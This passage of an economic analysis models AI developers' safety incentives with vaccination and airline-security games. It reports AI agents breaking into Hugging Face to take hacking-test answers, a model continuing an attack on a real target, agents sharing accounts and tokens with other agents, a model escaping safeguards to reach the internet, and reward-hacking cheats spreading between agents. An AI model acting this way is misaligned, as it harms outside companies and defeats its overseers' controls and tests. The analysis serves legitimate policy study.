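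Suppose there is a 10% chance that the vendor's tests are faulty, and that faulty tests give each of the four developers a 50% chance of an incident. Each developer then faces a 5% risk of an incident.

| What happens | Risk to developer A | Risk to each other developer | Expected number of developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the tests | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| A checks and fixes only its own tests | 0% | 5% | 0.15 |
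| A checks and tells the vendor, which fixes all tests | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The vendor checks | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A private check protects A completely but does nothing for A's rivals, so premise 2 fails for it. The rivals have nothing to free-ride on, and A will make the check whenever it is worth the money to A. But if A reports the fault to the vendor, three quarters of the benefit goes to the other developers. If a thorough inspection of the vendor cost 6% of the loss from an incident, no developer would pay for it alone to remove its own 5% risk, even though the inspection would reduce the four developers' combined expected losses by 20% of the loss from one incident. This is the same kind of shortfall as in the vaccination game, although nothing has spread from firm to firm. The remedy is also simpler than herd immunity, because one inspection is enough for everyone.

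In this example, an observer could also easily mistake a common cause for contagion. A developer's risk is 5% on average but 50% once another developer has had an incident, even though the first incident did nothing to the second developer. The risk is higher because an incident means the tests are faulty.

Anthropic's earliest real incidents were in April and Google's were in May. If Anthropic had noticed in April and told Irregular, Irregular might have closed the connection before Google's tests began. Anthropic lists several measures that either side could have taken, including checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs while tests ran. Watching the logs is difficult because, according to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity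 by design.

A developer's own safety training still affected the damage to outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of Anthropic's three models, continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it recognised this. Google's model also stopped, according to Sabin. Better training at one developer would therefore have helped the companies its model attacked, but not the other developers.

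Some clusters of incidents cannot be classified from public information. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes a morning when Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25. OpenAI's services followed at 10:43, and all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. A fault at a shared supplier could explain the outages, and the companies' own explanations did not establish the cause. Customers may also have left the failed services and overloaded ChatGPT, in which case preventing the first outages would have prevented the last one. Claude and Grok failed too close together for one to have overloaded the other this way, but OpenAI's outage came more than an hour later, which was enough time for customers to switch.

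### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident, which had no connection with Irregular, is a clear case of direct harm. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the company had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents they were. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their hacking test, so they broke in and took them.

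Preventing OpenAI's incident would have prevented the harm to Hugging Face, so premise 2 holds here. OpenAI's containment protected other companies, and when it failed, Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to cause. But the harm did not spread from Hugging Face to its customers. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and it saw no evidence of wider damage there either. In epidemic terms, the first case infected several others, but none of those infected anyone else. Such an outbreak has no herd immunity threshold because it dies out without intervention.

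These incidents support Premise 4 less well. The models chose Hugging Face because of what it might be storing. A company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry is more likely to hold something an AI agent is looking for, so a hub may still run a greater risk than other firms. But nobody could have predicted this attack by counting Hugging Face's business links to OpenAI. Another victim, the security company that ran Claude's malicious package, was even harder to foresee. It ran the package because it routinely downloads new packages and scans them for malware, and Claude did not know that the company existed.

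One episode can therefore involve several routes. The faulty tests were a common cause of incidents at four developers, and each developer's models then directly harmed outsiders. A developer deciding how much to spend on containing its models will probably give the outsiders' losses little weight unless it expects to pay for them.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Within days, people were citing the attack in arguments about companies that had nothing to do with it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models' safeguards can sometimes be removed, and nobody can recall the copies if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI's models were not open-weight, but people worried that open-weight models would soon be able to do the same. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that common estimates put open-weight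 models three to six months behind.

On July 24, many companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later. Three days after the letter, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber-defence. Anthropic joined neither effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban, but called for the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain capability level before release.

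Perrigo reads the industry's campaign as an attempt to head off a crackdown. If that is right, OpenAI's incident burdened other companies through a shared reaction, though so far only by leading them to campaign against a ban that the government had not announced. The counterfactual test is also less conclusive here than for the break-in itself. On July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. At least some open-weight models were therefore under threat before anyone outside OpenAI knew of its part in the attack, and the incident can at most have made that threat more pressing.

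The incident left the makers of open-weight models with a new threat, but also a new argument in their favour. Hugging Face said it had needed a Chinese open-weight model to detect the intrusion, after a closed model refused to help. Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need models they can run and adapt themselves.

The reaction has been more immediate for companies that test AI models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the attention Irregular received after three developers named it. OpenAI said after its own two cases that it would review how it works with outside testers in general, including when to allow internet access and what monitoring to require. As a result, testers that made no mistake may face stricter terms.

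### Why customers may blame a whole industry

Even rational customers can respond to one developer's incident by trusting other developers less. Most customers can compare two models' abilities by giving both the same task, but they can't compare how often the models fail dangerously, because dangerous failures are rare. Anthropic's review found 6 bad runs in 141,006. At that rate, a customer who ran 1,000 such tests would have only about a 4% chance of seeing even one. A rival that really is safer therefore has little evidence to show customers, who have to judge its product partly by what happens to similar ones.

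Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer thinks the technology is equally likely to be fragile or sound. If it is fragile, every developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and if it is sound, the chance is 2%. The customer therefore puts the risk at any one developer at 11%. Developer A then has an incident. Incidents are ten times as likely if the technology is fragile, so the customer now thinks it about 91% likely to be fragile. The customer correctly raises the estimated risk at developer B to 18%, even though B has done nothing wrong.

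If A had instead gone the year without an incident, the estimate for B would have fallen only from 11% to 10%, so one firm's failure can hurt its rivals much more than one safe year helps them. B could avoid this reaction by proving that its own risk was 2%, but spending more on safety does not protect it if customers cannot check the result. Customers would also leave their estimate for B unchanged if they believed A's incident came from carelessness peculiar to A.

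This reasoning applies less to failures that customers can easily see. If one chatbot refuses harmless requests, a customer can try another and find out at once whether it does the same, so the blame is likely to stay with the developer responsible. Blame is more likely to spread to other developers when a failure is rare, severe and hard for outsiders to explain, and these failures also cause the largest losses.

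Evidence for this effect comes from the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that an accident at one American chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this spillover shrank after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. They measured the harm with an event study, which compares how a company's share price moved after an event with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market.

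A fall in share prices reflects everything that investors expect, so it may combine lost customers with the prospect of stricter regulation. The method would also be harder to apply to AI, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and a large loss of trust in their AI models might barely move their shares. Chemical accidents also have visible victims and a known location, whereas the public has much less information when an AI model breaks into a database. People might react less strongly, or they might spread the blame more widely because they lack details.

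A shared reaction also depends on the incident becoming public, and the law seldom requires that. Booth says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it risks killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or destroying property worth over $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet either threshold, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the industry would have avoided a damaging story, but Anthropic would not have had the same reason for its review, and Irregular's tests might have stayed connected to the internet for longer. Publicity about one firm's incident can therefore reduce trust in its rivals while helping them find a fault they share.

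### Contact between AI agents

None of the cases so far is a contact process, but AI agents can pass behaviour to one another in a way that resembles infection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Exploiting a grading flaw like this is called reward hacking.

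In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

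The gap between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that cheating spread through contact, because neighbours who face the same impossible test might all cheat independently, just as developers with the same vendor had similar incidents. Some of the cheating did begin without contact. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which may explain why some cheated without a cheating neighbour.

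Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent could see. Adding a single cheat, labelled as accepted, to the record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third. In large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. Removing the first cheat would therefore have prevented many of the later ones. An agent that copies a cheat also exposes its own neighbours to it, so the spread of cheating meets the definition of a contact process.

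Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better than rejections. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. An honest agent that warns others therefore protects them as well as itself, as premise 2 requires. But even with a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

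The spread also had limits. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents shown an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

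Spread among firms would differ from this in several ways. The agents in Vaid's networks all ran on the same model, so they shared the same weaknesses, and the results for Claude suggest that a habit might die out when it reaches another developer's model. The agents could also read one another's graded work, which competing developers do not normally share. Cheating on a programming test is not yet an incident that costs a firm money. Most importantly, when bad behaviour spreads among one company's agents, much of the harm falls on that company, so it has good reason to stop the spread. The vaccination game predicts that players will invest too little in protection because the benefits go to other players, and agents that belong to one firm are not separate players in that sense.

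Agents from different developers have come into contact at least once. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found these and used them. OpenAI adds that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

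OpenAI's model could not have taken that particular action without the first agent's token, so the case passes the counterfactual test. It is still only a small piece of evidence, because one institute had put both models in the same test with the same open connection, which gave their actions a common cause as well. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, and neither developer suffered an incident in its own systems because of the other's agent. The vaccination game would apply to this kind of contact only if agents from competing firms regularly read and reused each other's work in places such as public code repositories where no single developer pays to clean up what agents leave behind.

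## Whether safety work shields a firm from others' failures

Premise 3, that a firm gains less from protection as others protect themselves, assumes that protection is complete. Much AI safety work may protect a firm only partially, leaving it exposed to other firms' failures.

Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, divide such problems into three classes, using airline baggage, vaccines and research as examples. An airline that screens only the bags its own passengers check in is only partly protected, because a bomb can still arrive in a bag from another carrier. In December 1988, terrorists checked in a bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag travelled through Frankfurt to London and onto Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London, because each airline assumed it had been inspected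 in Malta.

A person who receives a fully effective vaccine can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. An airline can also protect itself completely by checking the bags it receives from other carriers as well as its own. El Al did this, but most airlines thought it would take too long. Research is a separate case because it produces shared knowledge, which also benefits firms that did not fund it.

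### The most a firm will pay

Here p is the probability of an accident that starts at the firm itself (in the vaccination game, p stood for uptake), L is the loss from such an accident, and q is the expected loss from accidents that start at other firms. If the firm can suffer the loss only once, harm from outside matters only when no accident has started at the firm, so without protection it expects to lose pL + (1 − p)q.

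A firm that buys partial protection at cost c still faces q, so it expects to lose c + q. This is the better choice as long as c is below

partial protection: p(L − q)

A firm that buys complete protection pays c and faces no further risk, so it invests as long as c is below

complete protection: pL + (1 − p)q

When other firms protect themselves, q falls, which raises the limit for partial protection and lowers the limit for complete protection. Partial protection is like a sprinkler in a flat, which is of little use if a neighbour's fire will probably destroy the flat anyway, but becomes more useful once the neighbours have sprinklers too.

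In an invented example, two developers each have a 20% chance of causing their own accident and would lose 100 if they did. Each also expects to lose 30 because of the other if the other is unprotected, and nothing if the other is protected.

| | Limit if the other is unprotected | Limit if the other is protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial protection | 14 | 20 | At a cost of 17, both invest or neither does |
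| Complete protection | 44 | 20 | At a cost of 30, exactly one invests |

If protection is partial and costs 17, each developer loses 17 if both invest and 44 if neither does. A developer that invests alone loses 47, which is 3 more than if it had not invested, but it reduces the other's loss by 24. Both investing and neither investing are Nash equilibria, so the developers may be stuck not investing simply because each expects the other not to invest. Each has more reason to invest when the other does (their choices are strategic complements), so premise 3 fails.

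With complete protection at a cost of 30, one developer pays 30 and the other free-rides with an expected loss of 20. Premise 3 holds, but this outcome is not wasteful, because a second investment would cost 30 and remove an expected loss of only 20. Heal and Kunreuther reach the opposite conclusion for the matching case of two people and a vaccine, but their sum includes a risk of infection from the vaccinated person, which is zero in their own payoff table. Underinvestment appears at higher costs. If complete protection costs 50, neither developer invests and together they lose 88, whereas a single investment would reduce the total to 70.

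The formula for shared knowledge resembles the one for complete protection. Suppose two developers can each search for a fix to a flaw that both their models have. A search succeeds half the time, and a fix is worth 40 to each developer, no matter which one finds it. A developer will pay up to 20 to search if the other is not searching, but only 10 if the other is, because its own success then matters only when the other fails. If a search costs 25, neither developer searches, even though a single search would give them a combined expected benefit of 40.

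Expecting help also reduces effort when players can choose how hard to try. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two players who each choose the chance that their own protective measure succeeds, where one success protects both. In this model, if effort is fairly burdensome, a player who expects no help might aim for a 50% chance of success, while one who expects equal effort from the other aims for 33%. The chance that at least one measure succeeds is 56% if both players expect help, compared with 75% if neither expects it.

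### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) point out in *Interdependent Security* that partial protection can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with two developers, this happens when investing costs between 20 and 44. Each developer then does better by not investing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both invested.

Journalists and employees have described AI companies in similar terms. A 2026 Axios article is titled *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

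What would help depends on whether the name is right. If protection costs 17, a developer will want to invest as long as it has good reason to believe that the other will, so common knowledge can solve the problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. If protection costs 30, a developer does better by breaking a promise to invest even if it believes the other will keep theirs, so the developers would need something that makes breaking the agreement worse than keeping it.

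### Losses that happen once and losses that add up

Everything said so far about partial protection assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give bankruptcy and being struck off a professional register as examples of such losses. If another firm's accident has already bankrupted a company, the company gains nothing from having prevented an accident of its own.

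This reasoning no longer holds if losses add up. An unprotected firm then expects to lose pL + q and a partially protected one c + q, so q cancels out and the limit on c is pL, which is 20 in the example whatever the other developer does. The developers' choices are therefore neither complements nor substitutes under partial protection. They are still substitutes under complete protection, because the limit falls from 50 to 20 when the other developer invests.

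In an intermediate case, where an outside accident would make half of the firm's own loss irrelevant, the limit for partial protection rises only from 17 to 20. The effect can reverse if a regulator forgives one incident but closes a company after two. Harm from outside then makes a firm's own accident more damaging, so the firm has more reason to protect itself when others do not, and premise 3 holds even for partial protection.

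The losses from the AI incidents of 2026 mostly seem to add up. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face and in August that a model had exploited another company's website, and the first incident did not spare OpenAI the losses from the second. For incidents of this size, a developer's spending on its own model's behaviour should depend little on what other developers spend. Losses that a developer could suffer only once, such as bankruptcy or a permanent ban on its main product, are larger.

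### Leaky vaccines and leaky safeguards

Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) show in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* how an imperfect vaccine can cause the switch from strategic substitutes to complements that *The Vaccination Game* describes. They extend Bauch and Earn's model with a leaky vaccine, which lowers the chance of infection at each exposure but never to zero. When the disease is widespread, the vaccine mostly delays infection. As more people vaccinate, exposures become rarer and a vaccinated person is more likely to avoid infection for life.

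For example, with an R0 of 10 and a vaccine that blocks 80% of infections at each exposure, their formulas give the following lifetime risks.

| | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else vaccinates | 90% | 64% | 26 points |
| Everybody else vaccinates | 83% | 50% | 33 points |

At a relative cost of 0.3, vaccinating is worthwhile if everybody else does it but not if nobody does, so universal vaccination and no vaccination are both equilibria. Uptake falls to zero if it starts below about 70% and rises to 100% if it starts above that. With a perfect vaccine at the same relative cost, the only equilibrium would be 86% uptake.

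Augsburger and colleagues find that several equilibria can exist once R0 exceeds about 2.62. They warn that unless a mandate pushes coverage past the threshold between them, a population could end up where no one vaccinates. For less infectious diseases, the simpler model with a perfect vaccine is good enough.

An imperfect vaccine does not by itself cause the switch. An all-or-nothing vaccine works fully in, say, 80% of people and not at all in the rest. Its benefit is always 80% of an unvaccinated person's risk. That risk falls as uptake rises, so the benefit falls too, as in the basic game. Leduc and Momot prove a similar result for networks in *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems*. If protection reduces a player's total risk by a fixed share, even a small one, choices remain strategic substitutes and there is a single equilibrium.

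AI safeguards are probably more like leaky vaccines. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a single success is enough to cause an accident. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts, and success is almost certain with a thousand. The filter is therefore worth much more when there are few attacks, so anything other firms do to reduce the number of attacks makes it a better investment.

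Partial protection can also change how much contact people choose to have. *Free and Perfectly Safe but Only Partially Effective Vaccines Can Harm Everyone*, by Talamàs and Vohra, models people who choose their partners. When a partly effective vaccine arrives, riskier interactions become more attractive, and one person's riskier behaviour encourages another's. The harm from the extra contact can outweigh the vaccine's direct benefit. A developer that trusts its filters might similarly connect its agents to more outside systems, which would raise the risk for itself and for others.

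### The hub's incentive reverses

Whether hubs invest first also depends on the kind of protection. Leduc and Momot find, as Hota and Sundaram did, that hubs protect themselves first when protection is complete. But when it is partial, Leduc and Momot find that players with few links invest and hubs do not.

The reason is the same as for the sprinkler. In another invented example, a firm has a 20% chance of causing its own accident, and each unprotected neighbour has a 10% chance of passing harm to it. The firm can suffer a loss of 100, but only once.

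| | Limit for partial protection | Limit for complete protection |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with 2 unprotected neighbours | 16 | 35 |
| Hub with 10 unprotected neighbours | 7 | 72 |

If partial protection costs 10, the small firm buys it and the hub does not, because the hub will probably suffer the loss anyway. The other firms would benefit more if the hub bought it, since an accident at a hub can reach the most firms. Leduc and Momot also show that when several equilibria exist, every player does at least as well in one with more investment. In that case, an industry stuck at a low level of investment could have invested more without leaving any firm worse off.

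The prediction about hubs holds for a very large population in which players know how many links they have but not whom they are linked to. AI developers are few and know one another well. Leduc and Momot give an example of partial protection in which five players in a star know their whole network. The number of links no longer matters in that example, and either all five players invest or none do.

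### When every firm pays for any accident

The most serious accidents might harm every developer equally, whoever caused them. For example, a government might halt all advanced AI development after a single disaster. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that five developers each lose 100 if any of them has an accident. Each has a 10% chance of causing one, which it can reduce to zero by protecting itself.

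A developer's protection makes a difference only if none of the others has an accident. Its private gain is therefore 10% of 100, multiplied by the chance that none of the others has an accident. The gain to the group is five times as large because all five developers avoid the same loss.

| Other developers protected | Chance of an accident elsewhere | Private gain from protection | Gain to the group |
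|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 6.6 | 33 |
| 1 | 27% | 7.3 | 36 |
| 2 | 19% | 8.1 | 41 |
| 3 | 10% | 9.0 | 45 |
| 4 | 0% | 10.0 | 50 |

A single unprotected developer still exposes all five to a 10% risk, and the last developer to invest gains the most from investing. There is therefore no herd immunity threshold here.

If protection costs 8, a developer that expects no one else to invest will not invest, since it would gain only 6.6 from protection. But if two developers commit to investing, a third would gain 8.1, so it joins them. The fourth would then gain 9.0 and the fifth 10.0, so they join too. Heal and Kunreuther use the term "critical coalition" for a group whose investment leads all the others to invest, and they call the resulting change "tipping".

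The commitment has to be believable because, before a third developer joins, either of the first two would be better off by 0.7 if it backed out. Once all five have invested, a developer that backed out would be worse off by 2, so the arrangement no longer depends on promises.

The size of the critical coalition depends on the cost of protection. One developer is enough at a cost of 7, but it takes three at 8.5 and four at 9.5. At a cost of 12, no coalition can lead the rest to protect themselves, because even the last developer would gain only 10 from doing so. All five then stay unprotected, with a combined expected loss of 205, although protecting everyone would cost 60.

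In this example, the group is better off with universal protection than with none at any cost up to 41 per developer. Leaders can tip the others into investing only when the cost is between 6.6 and 10. Between 10 and 41, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that invests anyway pays the cost without giving the others a reason to follow. So even where safety choices are complements, voluntary leadership may work only for the cheaper measures.

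The more unprotected developers there are, the less a firm gains by being the first to protect itself. With 20 instead of five, the private gain would be 1.4. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) find the same pattern in computer networks where one infected machine can infect all the others. The benefit of protecting any one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. A bomb in a suitcase, by contrast, destroys only one plane, so even with many airlines, the expected loss from all the others is at most 63% of L. An AI accident could resemble the bomb, as with a break-in at one company, or the computer infection, as with a flaw that attackers can exploit again and again.

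### Who can tip the rest

Developers differ in how much danger they pose to others, which makes some of them more useful as leaders. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper gives an example with three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 if a bomb exploded on one of its planes. Security costs 85 at each of the first two airlines and 200 at the third. The third airline has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, compared with 10% for each of the first two.

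When no airline invests, the first two would each pay at most 63 for security. Once the third invests, each would pay up to 90, and both invest. Their expected costs fall from 433 each to 85 each, and the third's falls from 352 to 200. Heal and Kunreuther note that the first two could profitably pay the third to invest first.

If security at one of the smaller airlines cost 95 instead of 85, that airline would invest only after both of the others had, which would raise its limit to 100. This is a cascade, in which each investment brings about the next.

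The smallest critical coalition consists of the firms that endanger others most, which may not be the firms most at risk. It exists only if losses do not fully add up, because otherwise one firm's partial protection does not affect another's decision.

A later version, *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther 2007), also states that the smallest critical coalition is the cheapest to persuade. The proof in the 2004 paper shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, which is a weaker claim. Suppose persuading a hub would cost 9, and its investment would tip two smaller firms. If persuading each smaller firm would cost only 2, and the two together would tip the hub, the larger coalition would be cheaper, at 4. A government that wants to start a cascade among AI developers should therefore not assume it must begin with the biggest.

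Deliberate attackers can make tipping easier. Heal and Kunreuther consider terrorists who look for the airline with the weakest security. Each airline that invests makes the unprotected ones more likely targets, which gives them more reason to invest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* likewise assumes that an attacker studies a firm's defences before choosing how to strike. When one developer improves its security against theft of AI models or customer data, its rivals may therefore improve theirs, partly because attackers turn to them instead.

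### Which kind of protection developers buy

AI safety work includes all three kinds of protection.

| Example of safety work | Kind | When others do the same, a developer's reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a company's systems so that outside agents cannot get in and its own cannot get out | Complete, against break-ins | Weakens |
| Training a model not to attack other companies | Partial | Strengthens if the loss can happen only once, and otherwise stays about the same |
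| Developing a test for dangerous behaviour and publishing it | Shared knowledge | Weakens |

A safety measure can protect a firm fully against one kind of harm and only partly against another. Isolated servers keep out a rival's agents, but they do not help if the rival's accident leads a government to halt every developer's releases. A company's own safety work cannot fully protect it from that reaction. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for break-ins and research, and least plausible for a disaster that would shut down the whole industry.

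Much of the work that developers describe as safety gives a firm only partial protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train and examine it. Both kinds of work make a developer's own model safer but do little to protect the developer from other developers' models.

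Developers can sometimes turn safety work that protects only themselves into work that also protects others. A developer that checked a shared vendor's tests, as in the Irregular case, would protect only itself until it told other developers about the fault. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) criticises several earlier models for letting players reduce only the risk that starts with themselves, when in practice they can also act together against risks from others. An airline could help pay for a partner's baggage screening, and AI developers could share the cost of inspecting a vendor.

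Safety work on a shared model has effects like those of shared knowledge. In Tsoy's model, the supplier of a language model and the firm that builds on it both contribute safety training to the same total. Returns to that total diminish, so the more the supplier does, the less the firm gains from extra training. A firm that cuts back for this reason is free-riding, in the sense of premise 3, on its supplier rather than its competitors.

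### Whether leaders have tipped others

Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", assumes that safety choices are complements, so that one company's good practices lead others to match them. Amodei also expects other companies to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Access to these methods could weaken a rival's reason to do its own safety research, even as it makes the rival's products safer.

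Amodei's mechanism also differs from the one in Heal and Kunreuther's model, where a firm invests after others do because their investment has reduced the danger it faces from outside. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Competition for staff could make rivals match each other's safety work even if accidents never spread between them. It would also have this effect when losses add up, a case in which the airline model predicts no tipping.

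Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is enough. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it wants to hear about, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also argues that by leading the field, Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race to make AI safe and a faster race to make it more powerful, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

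The best-known example of possible tipping is the written safety policy. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that the other companies followed within a few months. More than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans by the time of the Paris AI summit. But governments were asking for such plans in the same period, so the companies may have been responding to governments rather than to one another. Writing a policy also costs much less than delaying a product. In the example with five developers, the developers need no leader to adopt a measure that costs less than 6.6.

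The events of September 12, 2026, looked even more like a cascade. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. But endorsing an essay requires almost nothing of a company, and Berkowitz questions whether the companies will agree on what "slow" means and follow through. All four men also faced the same threat of a crackdown by Congress, which gave each a reason to speak up whatever the others did.

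*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) separates what one company can do alone from what requires agreement. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei wrote that common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would require companies to coordinate, in some cases with government support. This division fits the model if the reduction in a company's own risk outweighs the burden of giving evaluators access, but not the losses from slowing down alone.

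Anthropic did take a costlier step alone in November, when it delayed training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence later the same day. OpenAI had already delayed training in September, but only after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Because that delay came first and had a separate cause, it is not evidence that one company's restraint leads to another's. Better evidence would be a rival delaying its training after Anthropic did, without an incident of its own.

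## When a rival's failure is a gain

Competition among AI developers has two effects that the vaccination game leaves out. Safety work can slow a developer down, letting a less careful rival release a better product first. But when a rival has an incident, some of its customers may move to the careful developer. Competition could therefore weaken or strengthen a developer's reasons to invest in safety, depending on which effect is larger. Gaining customers from a rival's failure contradicts premise 5, that another player's harm is never one's own gain.

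### Customers who leave after an incident

A developer can gain business from a rival's incident only if customers are willing to switch, and many are. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million consumers up to April 2026 in *Competition in Generative AI*. Only 20% to 45% of paying customers stayed for a year, depending on the provider, which is less than for many other subscriptions. Consumers also cared much less about which provider they used than about having an AI service at all. The data cover paid consumer subscriptions but not business contracts, which matter more to some developers than others. Consumers brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but only about 20% of Anthropic's.

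Some users switched from ChatGPT to Claude in February 2026. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract on a Friday after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). OpenAI replaced it in a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store. Axios noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. Users were objecting to one company's decision, not a malfunction, so they had no reason to suspect its rivals of the same thing. After a safety failure, customers may wonder whether another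 developer's model would have done any better.

The gain also depends on the developers' relative sizes. According to Egan and colleagues, 2.4% of American consumers paid for an OpenAI product in April 2026, and 0.5% paid for an Anthropic one. If a tenth of OpenAI's paying customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's paying customer base would grow by nearly half. If a tenth of Anthropic's moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's would grow by about 2%. A small developer therefore has more to gain from a large rival's incident than the large rival does from the small developer's.

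The limit on spending for partial protection is p(L − q), where q is the expected loss from other firms' accidents. Business won through those accidents lowers q. In the earlier invented example, a developer's own accident had a 20% chance (p) and would cost it 100 (L), and q was 30 as long as the rival was unprotected. Suppose the rival's accidents also bring in new business with an expected value of 40. Then q is 30 − 40, or −10, and the limit is 0.2 × (100 + 10), or 22. If the rival protects itself, q is zero and the limit is 20.

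| Expected business won from the rival | q | Limit if the rival is unprotected | Limit if the rival is protected | Choices are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 | 20 | Complements |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 20 | Complements |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 40 | −10 | 22 | 20 | Substitutes |

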